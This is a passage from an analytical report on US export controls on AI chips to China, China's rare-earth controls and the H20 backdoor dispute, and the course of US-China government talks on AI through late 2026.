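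The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the connection test, and created a lower tier of controls that starts at a TPP of 2,400 for most data-centre chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP 32 points below that threshold. The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H200's speed but reads memory at 83% of it. Because inference depends heavily on memory speed, a limit that would slow Chinese training did much less to slow inference.

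The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed the decision, although the chip had not changed. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology, a commercial and strategic reason that has little to do with whether the PLA could use an H20.

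In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, made this a rule. Officials previously refused licences by default, but they now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The government was thus willing to license the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 it had blocked nine months earlier. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, while the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

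### The buyer's identity

The Entity List is the bureau's register of companies, institutes and people that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to send them American technology, even goods that anyone else could buy freely, and the bureau usually refuses to grant one. The list works best against large, stable organisations with known names, and badly against the PLA's newer suppliers, most of which CSET found to be young private companies under no US sanctions.

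A listed company may also own unlisted ones. The United States put Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, on the list in 2023, but not Aivres, its subsidiary in California. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that traced at least $5.6 billion of Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was for computers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. Using thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, the newspaper found that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. The exports may have been legal, and the named customers are internet companies rather than military units. An Nvidia spokesman said that the company does not support diversion and sells only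 to well-known partners who help it comply with the rules.

The bureau had already written a remedy in September 2025, when it extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year under a trade truce with China, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gives 9 November 2026 as the last day of the suspension, after which the rule returns automatically. China's part of the truce included licences for exports of rare earths and other minerals. Washington had temporarily given up a restriction it justified on security grounds in exchange for supplies it needed more urgently.

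A broader identity test is based on the buyer's nationality. Since 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. The requirement covers civilian and military buyers alike. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and exporters became less sure that the nationality requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that this uncertainty may have let Chinese AI companies obtain Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and had applied all along.

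Smugglers lie about who the buyer is. The owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the US Justice Department said in December 2025 that the company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Proven cases account for little of the smuggling that analysts believe takes place. At about $30,000 a chip, the Hao Global case involved about 5,000 chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 were smuggled into China through 2025.

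### The declared use

An end-use control is a rule that depends on who will use a good and for what. US law has long required a licence for many exports to China if the supplier knows that they are for a military use or a military user. Military users include armed forces, national police and intelligence services, as well as private organisations whose work supports military uses. A drone company that sells to the PLA could qualify. But the rule depends on what the supplier knows, and a buyer trying to avoid it will not disclose a military use or connection.

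The January 2026 terms for the H200 rely heavily on declarations. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no such user will have remote access to them. It must describe how the Chinese buyer guards the building and screens customers, and list any customers in China, Russia, Iran or five other places who will rent the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees.

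Two further conditions protect American customers. Sales to China must not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them. The total TPP of a product shipped to China also may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to US customers since launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, this cap alone would let it send 500,000 to China. That would increase the recorded holdings of Chinese companies at the end of 2025 by about half.

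Before shipment, the chips must be tested by an independent laboratory that is located and headquartered in the United States and has no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but not that the e-commerce company on the application will still be using it for e-commerce in two years. The bureau depends on the exporter for that assurance, and the exporter depends on the buyer. However, the rule says the bureau will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certification by methods it considers appropriate.

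The condition on trained models addresses a real risk, because the PLA can use models trained on chips it doesn't have. But as written, the condition appears to apply only to buyers who rent out their chips. A Chinese company could train a model on its own H200s and publish it for anyone to download, and a PLA unit could then run it on a few servers it already has. Extending the condition to all buyers would rule out open publication, which is how DeepSeek and Alibaba distribute many of their best models, and few Chinese companies would accept such a licence.

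The January policy also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal. Caution about chips abroad is reasonable because they can be smuggled, but American officials could probably visit a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Inner Mongolia.

The terms have so far had little practical effect, mainly because Beijing has been reluctant to let its companies buy the chips.

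### Rented computing power

A company with a fast internet connection can use a chip on another continent almost as well as one in its own building. For most of the period of AI chip controls, doing so from China was legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, attributes this to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau said that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export law, because no goods, code or technology crossed the border. The bureau repeated the opinion in 2014, when AI chips were still a minor product. The opinion became important only after 2022, when Chinese companies that could no longer import the best chips began renting them in Southeast Asia.

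A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers much of this trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. Unusually, the release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule came out in the week of the president's trip to China, and the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales.

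The rule still regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental of computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that operators must count linked sites together, and that a later change of use also needs a licence. A data centre that begins with Indonesian customers and then takes on ByteDance is therefore covered. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

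The 12 million threshold equals about 760 H200s, at 15,824 each. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, those chips do about 3×10¹⁷ operations a second. They would take just over a year to train a model of GPT-4's class (10²⁵ operations) and more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but under four hours to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to 10 billion tokens of military documents. The threshold is therefore a sensible obstacle to frontier training, but it does almost nothing to prevent the kind of work for which PLA units have sought suppliers. Hindering frontier training is the stated aim. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the text as saying that the restrictions will undermine companies' ability "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for super intelligence, the White House's term for AI).

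The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass them on. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, presumably the kind that choose which video or product to show next. This second exemption is a rare attempt to single out a plainly civilian use, although the same chips could later run other software.

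One gap probably remains inside the United States. A data centre in Virginia that buys its chips from an American supplier exports nothing, so its Chinese customers appear to fall outside a rule that depends on exports and transfers abroad. American authorities can at least demand the data centre's records.

The most prominent suspected case of evasion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get round the controls. Nvidia said then that it had found no sign of diversion. Johnson writes that by November 2026 reports had linked a Megaspeed executive to $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*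 (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that US officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports of a relationship with her, and has told Congress that he shared no sensitive information with anyone.

These are still allegations, and neither article reports a charge, penalty or ruling against Megaspeed. The size of the deals is not in itself evidence of a crime, since a company that rents out computing power has to buy many chips. The legal question is where the chips went. Shipping them to China without a licence would have been illegal throughout, but letting Chinese customers remotely use chips in Singapore or Malaysia was probably lawful under the bureau's old opinions. The bureau now seems less willing to accept that such remote use was lawful. Morrison Foerster says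 the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind.

### Bills before Congress

The export controls described so far rest on regulations that the executive branch can change without a vote, as it did three times in 2025 and 2026 with the H20 and H200 chips. Many members of Congress want to write some of the limits into law. Three bills have been considered together as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and a fourth overlaps with them.

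| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and gives Congress power over advanced chip exports | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires businesses to track their chips, to combat smuggling | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China | In the defence bill, in a softened form |
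| Remote Access Security Act | Brings the renting of controlled chips under export law | Passed by the House as a separate bill; the defence bill has its own provision on remote access |

Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, got the first of these into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026) reported that month, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that China objected to the whole group. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include all three, which was the last approval they needed. A senior House Republican released the bill's text, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December, and the House could vote within days. The Senate would then still need to pass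 the bill and the president to sign it.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would also oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. The Remote Access Security Act has a similar aim, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) notes that the House passed it 369 to 22. A statute would give the November rule a stronger legal basis, because the bureau could regulate rented computing power directly instead of through the chips.

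None of the bills would make it easier to tell civilian from military use. The Chip Security Act comes closest, but a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. The Overwatch Act would mainly limit the president's discretion. During those 18 months, the Trump administration would be unable to trade away the Blackwell ban as it did the affiliates rule in 2025. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether one thinks the chips are worth bargaining with. The MATCH Act targets China's ability to make its own chips. McGuire said that even the softened version would ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can still buy.

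### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's output, which is still under 4% of Nvidia's, partly because of restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Stronger evidence is that Chinese companies rent billions of dollars' worth of Blackwell servers in Southeast Asia and buy chips from smugglers, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei could supply what they needed at home. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad.

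The controls created only part of the gap. The largest American technology companies spend so much on computing clusters that they would be far ahead of their Chinese rivals even in an open market. Some of this year's shortage in China also exists because the Chinese government has held back purchases of H200s that the US government was prepared to license. Moonshot's forecast is better evidence of the controls' effect because it concerns a specific loss of access, but it comes second-hand from people who may want the rule relaxed.

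Opponents of the controls argue that the United States has given up revenue and influence and helped to build a competitor it cannot control. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Huawei's AI chips, because Nvidia's were faster and came with software that engineers already knew. Since the controls removed that option, each Huawei sale has helped to pay for the next design, and each Chinese engineer who adapts a program to Ascend chips makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, and by 2025 some PLA affiliates were also seeking its chips. Reopening the market may not reverse this, since China did not rush to accept the H200 when the United States offered it.

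China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would have supported Huawei without American pressure, though probably with less urgency and fewer willing customers. Selling more Nvidia chips now would also probably do little to slow Huawei, because its output in 2026 depends mainly on how much memory and factory capacity it can get. If Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, as seems likely during a worldwide shortage, competition from Nvidia would take few of its sales. That would change once Chinese factories can produce chips in quantity, when a loyal domestic market would become much more important to Huawei.

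Both sides can therefore be right, over different periods. The controls very probably reduce the computing power China has today, and they probably also make it independent of American chips sooner. That independence does not look close, because Huawei would have to double its output more than four times to match Nvidia's 2026 output, and Nvidia's will keep growing. The disagreement is largely about how much the years before then matter. People who expect AI to give a decisive military advantage before the early 2030s have good reason to accept a stronger Huawei afterwards, while those who expect a long, gradual competition have better reason to worry about losing the Chinese market for good.

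The controls have a much weaker record of keeping chips from the PLA in particular. The performance limit is the most enforceable of the four tests, and it treats every Chinese buyer as a potential military one. The Entity List and the end-use declarations do try to distinguish military from civilian buyers, but they are the tests that a small military laboratory can most easily evade by using an unlisted supplier. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier AI, "for military and civilian purposes". That fairly describes what the rules now do, and it is close to China's complaint about them.

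## How China treats chips and rare earths as security matters

The Chinese government says the United States has no good security reason to withhold its AI chips, yet it warns Chinese companies that using them is dangerous. It takes both positions because China depends on a supplier that a rival government controls. The United States blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so a Chinese company planning a data centre that spring could not know whether the block would last.

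### The official complaint

On 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, two Chinese ministries condemned it. *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States had repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security and was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. He also accused it of "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for American rules that bind companies in other countries, such as a data centre operator in Malaysia. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry asked for consultation and threatened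 countermeasures if Washington persisted.

China has its own dual-use controls, so its officials cannot object to such controls in principle. They object to how much the United States counts as a security matter. Cai Cuihong, an AI governance scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, made the objection more precise in May 2026, when she warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes her remarks in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

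The complaint is partly fair, because the American performance limit applies regardless of who the buyer is. But neither ministry's statement mentions the PLA units that have asked suppliers for Nvidia chips, or those that want systems built on DeepSeek's models. These links to the military are the main American argument for controlling civilian chips.

### The H20 backdoor dispute

On 21 July 2025, a week after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, China's Ministry of State Security warned that makers might have built backdoors into some foreign chips. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than a device's owner to read its data or control it. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

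Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20 and hand over supporting documents. Fortune (2025) describes a fear that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. The statement did not describe any flaw found in an H20.

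Nvidia denied the accusation the same evening and later gave a fuller response in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in shutdown switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government backdoor that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia contrasted such switches with features like a phone's remote wipe, which the owner controls and can choose not to use.

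The public record supports Nvidia's denial that the H20 has a backdoor. With billions of dollars of sales at stake, Nvidia would have denied it in any case, but the regulator offered no technical evidence, and a secret switch would ruin the company if a customer found it. Still, a buyer can't prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. The United States has kept Huawei equipment out of its telephone networks for similar reasons.

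Chinese officials have more reason to worry about future chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". Geopolitechs treats such proposals as the regulator's main reason for acting. The Chip Security Act, then a new bill promoted by the regulator's critics in Washington, is now part of the annual defence bill. If that bill passes, American law will require chip tracking, and Nvidia's assurance about the H20 won't resolve concerns about later products.

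Nvidia's summons carried no penalty, and the fines that might have followed were trivial for the company, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The regulator opened one into Micron, the American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023, and Micron failed it on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of them too.

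The security warnings also helped Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick and Bessent had publicly described the H20 as a fourth-tier product whose sale would help hold back Huawei, which made Chinese commentators more suspicious of it. China's commerce ministry denied that China had asked for the chip's release. The Chinese government would have discouraged H20 purchases at that point whether it wanted to protect Huawei or feared sabotage, so the summons alone is not enough to determine which motive mattered more.

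### Guidance to buyers and the missing H200 orders

Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using H20s. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites people familiar with the notices, who said the advice was strongest for government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Beijing was separating sensitive uses from ordinary ones, which American officials find very hard to do. This is easier for Beijing because it can question both the buyer and the government office that ordered the work.

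The H200 was a more attractive chip, but the response was still unenthusiastic. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). If every buyer had ordered the maximum, the total would have been about 750,000 H200s, with roughly 70% as much computing power as Chinese companies were recorded as owning at the end of 2025.

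Almost none of those chips arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that shipments were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that he had seen "a paucity of orders" while the Chinese tried to build their own chips, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). President Trump had similarly said in May that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to".

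The Fudan analysis, by three research assistants at the university's AI governance centre, argues that this mistakes effect for cause. The American terms give the US government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raises Chinese fears of tampering. According to the analysis, Beijing believes that accepting these terms could mean recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. These are plausible reasons to hesitate, but they don't explain the notices about the H20 in the summer of 2025, before the testing requirement existed.

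For most of 2026, Chinese companies could also rent faster Blackwell chips abroad, which *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) calls a "crucial workaround" for companies training leading models. So their low orders for one older chip, offered on awkward terms, are poor evidence that they no longer want Nvidia's products.

The remote access rule of November 2026 has made renting harder, but Chinese companies have not clearly returned to the H200. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) cites four unnamed people familiar with the plans, who said the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) adds that Tencent is considering moving up to half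 of its Nvidia budget.

### Huawei as the substitute

Beijing's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes the company as leading the government's drive for self-sufficiency and aiming to make its Ascend chips run every AI model. That goal involves software as much as hardware. DeepSeek has already made its V4 model compatible with Ascend and other Chinese chips, so users of that model can switch from Nvidia with much less work.

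Beijing is also directly pressing large Chinese AI companies to use more local chips, according to market sources cited by Liu (2026) in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, should gain market share as a result.

Estimates differ on how far Chinese AI chips have replaced foreign ones in China. The Fudan analysis puts Chinese chips at more than 41% of the country's AI chip shipments in 2025. For the first half of 2026, the market research firm IDC put Nvidia at 34% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian trade report, says that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders,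 claimed in September that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Epoch AI also puts Huawei ahead, and IDC's 34% fits poorly with Nvidia's account of being shut out of the market. The shift towards Chinese chips is therefore more certain than which of the two companies leads.

Huawei can gain market share and still leave customers short of chips, because Tencent cannot buy Huawei's Ascend chips that SMIC lacks the capacity to make, however much it spends. Z.ai, a Chinese AI start-up, was behind schedule on its next flagship model by late November.

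### China's own dual-use controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, so manufacturers use these magnets in electric car motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift.

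China began restricting rare earths and related materials before the truce of 2025. In December 2024 MOFCOM banned exports of all dual-use goods to American military users or for American military purposes. The same notice generally prohibited sales to any American buyer of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025 MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. According to the law firm Pillsbury's tables of the controls, the rule did not cover electronic components made in China with rare-earth magnets.

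The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) applied to exports between countries outside China. A foreign exporter of certain magnets, magnet-containing parts or sputtering targets would need a Chinese permit if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. For a $5,000 motor module, $5 of Chinese dysprosium would be enough. Chip factories coat silicon wafers with atoms knocked off a block of material called a sputtering target. A Japanese company sending a target made of Chinese yttrium to TSMC in Taiwan would therefore have had to apply to Beijing. The notice also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, whatever the metals' value.

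MOFCOM set different standards for different users:

- It would in principle refuse foreign military users, buyers on its control and watch lists, and subsidiaries that listed companies owned by half or more. The United States had adopted a 50% ownership test for its Entity List the month before.
- It would in principle refuse anything for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military use, or that might improve "potential military capabilities".
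- It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the equipment and materials to produce them. The same treatment applied to research on AI with potential military uses.

Any capable general-purpose model has potential military uses, so the last clause could have covered most research at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that needed these goods. The chip clause covered every advanced AI chip, because Nvidia's and Huawei's designs all use processes well below 14 nanometres. Under case-by-case review, MOFCOM could approve supplies for a friendly chip factory and delay them for another, much as the later American policy on the H200 let Washington choose among Chinese buyers.

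MOFCOM defended the October measures in a statement carried by the metals news service SMM, pointing out that rare earths have both civilian and military uses. But Mayer Brown (2025), an American law firm, wrote that the rules caught a wide range of commercial goods "without reference to their national security applications". Chinese ministries make almost the same criticism of American chip controls. Geopolitechs calls the new rule China's version of the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to control goods made abroad with American technology. It also reports that ASML was preparing for disruption.

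China suspended the October rules in November 2025, before the 0.1% test could take effect, as part of its truce with Washington. It renewed the suspension a year later, but only for two months. The ban on exports to the American military has remained in force.

| Chinese control | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military ban, December 2024 | All dual-use goods for US military users or uses | In force |
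| Ban on chip materials, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for any US buyer; graphite gets stricter checks | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | Seven rare earths and their magnets, for any country | In force |
| Wider controls, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery materials, and foreign-made goods with Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

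AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) give the two expiry dates. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's Ministry of Commerce, told Global Times that the second extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also left China able to bring the rules back soon.

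### Two inputs, two countermeasures

Each government now controls something that the other's companies and armed forces need. The United States restricts AI chips, which China needs for chatbots and military planning, and China restricts rare earths, which the United States needs for cars and missiles and which chip factories also need. No one can tell by looking at a rare-earth magnet what it will be used in, so China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has to rely on the exporter's paperwork, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security does with chips.

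China's restrictions on rare earths can cause disruption faster than US restrictions on chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy new Nvidia chips can keep using its old ones and train its next model more slowly, while a carmaker that runs out of rare earth magnets may have to stop production within weeks. China's restrictions are therefore probably better suited to a short confrontation. But using them may weaken them sooner, since every interruption gives foreign buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, much as chip controls have given Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips.

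Like Washington, Beijing has bargained with controls that it justifies on security grounds. It kept its ban on exports to the American military but gave up only restrictions that fell heavily on civilians. This supports its claim to have a real military concern, but also suggests that the wider rules were largely for leverage. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that both governments formalised the truce's extension on 9 November, shortly before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

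### How much Beijing still wants American chips

MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) argues that self-sufficiency has made relief from chip controls less urgent for China, citing the absence of chip controls from the May 2026 summit in Beijing. The summit is weak evidence, because Trump first said the subject had not come up and then said it had. The unused H200 licences are much stronger evidence, because Chinese companies could have bought hundreds of thousands of good chips, but Beijing discouraged them from doing so.

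The other interpretation is that China still wants the controls lifted and is refusing only the terms on offer. Both ministries' November statements fit this interpretation, as does the Fudan analysis, which calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the two countries' AI talks and argues that China will not accept conditional approval in place of fair market access. Beijing has also objected to the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. China would gain more from access to that equipment than from a shipment of H200s, because it would help Huawei produce its own chips for years.

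The second reading fits more of the evidence, although self-sufficiency clearly matters to how China bargains. Beijing seems to want an end to the controls on equipment, memory and rented computing power, while limiting purchases of finished chips that would take customers from Huawei. Chinese companies probably just want the fastest chips they can get. Their interests differ most from the government's when a good Nvidia chip is available and Huawei has too few Ascends to sell.

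China's reaction to the remote access rule has been mild so far. On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the suspensions run out in January. If Beijing then lets the October rules take effect and cites the rented chips, that would be good evidence that it still badly wants American computing power.

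## Which AI topics the two governments discuss, and which they leave out

The two governments' AI talks cover dangers that both say they share and, since November 2026, a loosely worded rule about humans in military decisions. Washington has kept chips off the agenda. Chinese officials complain about American chip controls to the same people with whom they discuss AI safety, but as a trade issue. Neither side has offered to discuss how its own armed forces use AI.

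### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to a chronology from Fudan University. The round produced little, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call it a mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary. The United States sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation shifted to politics and trade. Beijing said afterwards that it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

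China did send some technical people. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the agencies in supporting roles. The Americans seem to have come to talk about risks from AI, while China seems to have seen the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. That aim made chip controls an obvious topic for China to raise.

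The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office. But when he and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit on military AI that the two countries' leaders had agreed on.

A civilian product helped restart the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Trump visited Beijing the following month. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was a "protocol" of best practices that would keep powerful models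 away from non-state actors. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that Washington kept its strict controls on the best chips and on advanced lithography machines, though it had eased the rules for the H200.

The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

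Xi was at the White House four days later. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, which would hold its next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both. The two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xinhua still called it AI. The governments separately promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

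Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule about military AI. He had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the SI Dialogue. Neither his interview nor China's official account of the meeting mentions a separate round of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the one due that month. The presidents' fourth meeting of the year is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main issue left to settle is tariffs, including proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's imports from the other, according to AsiaOne.

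### Dangers from criminals, terrorists and faulty models

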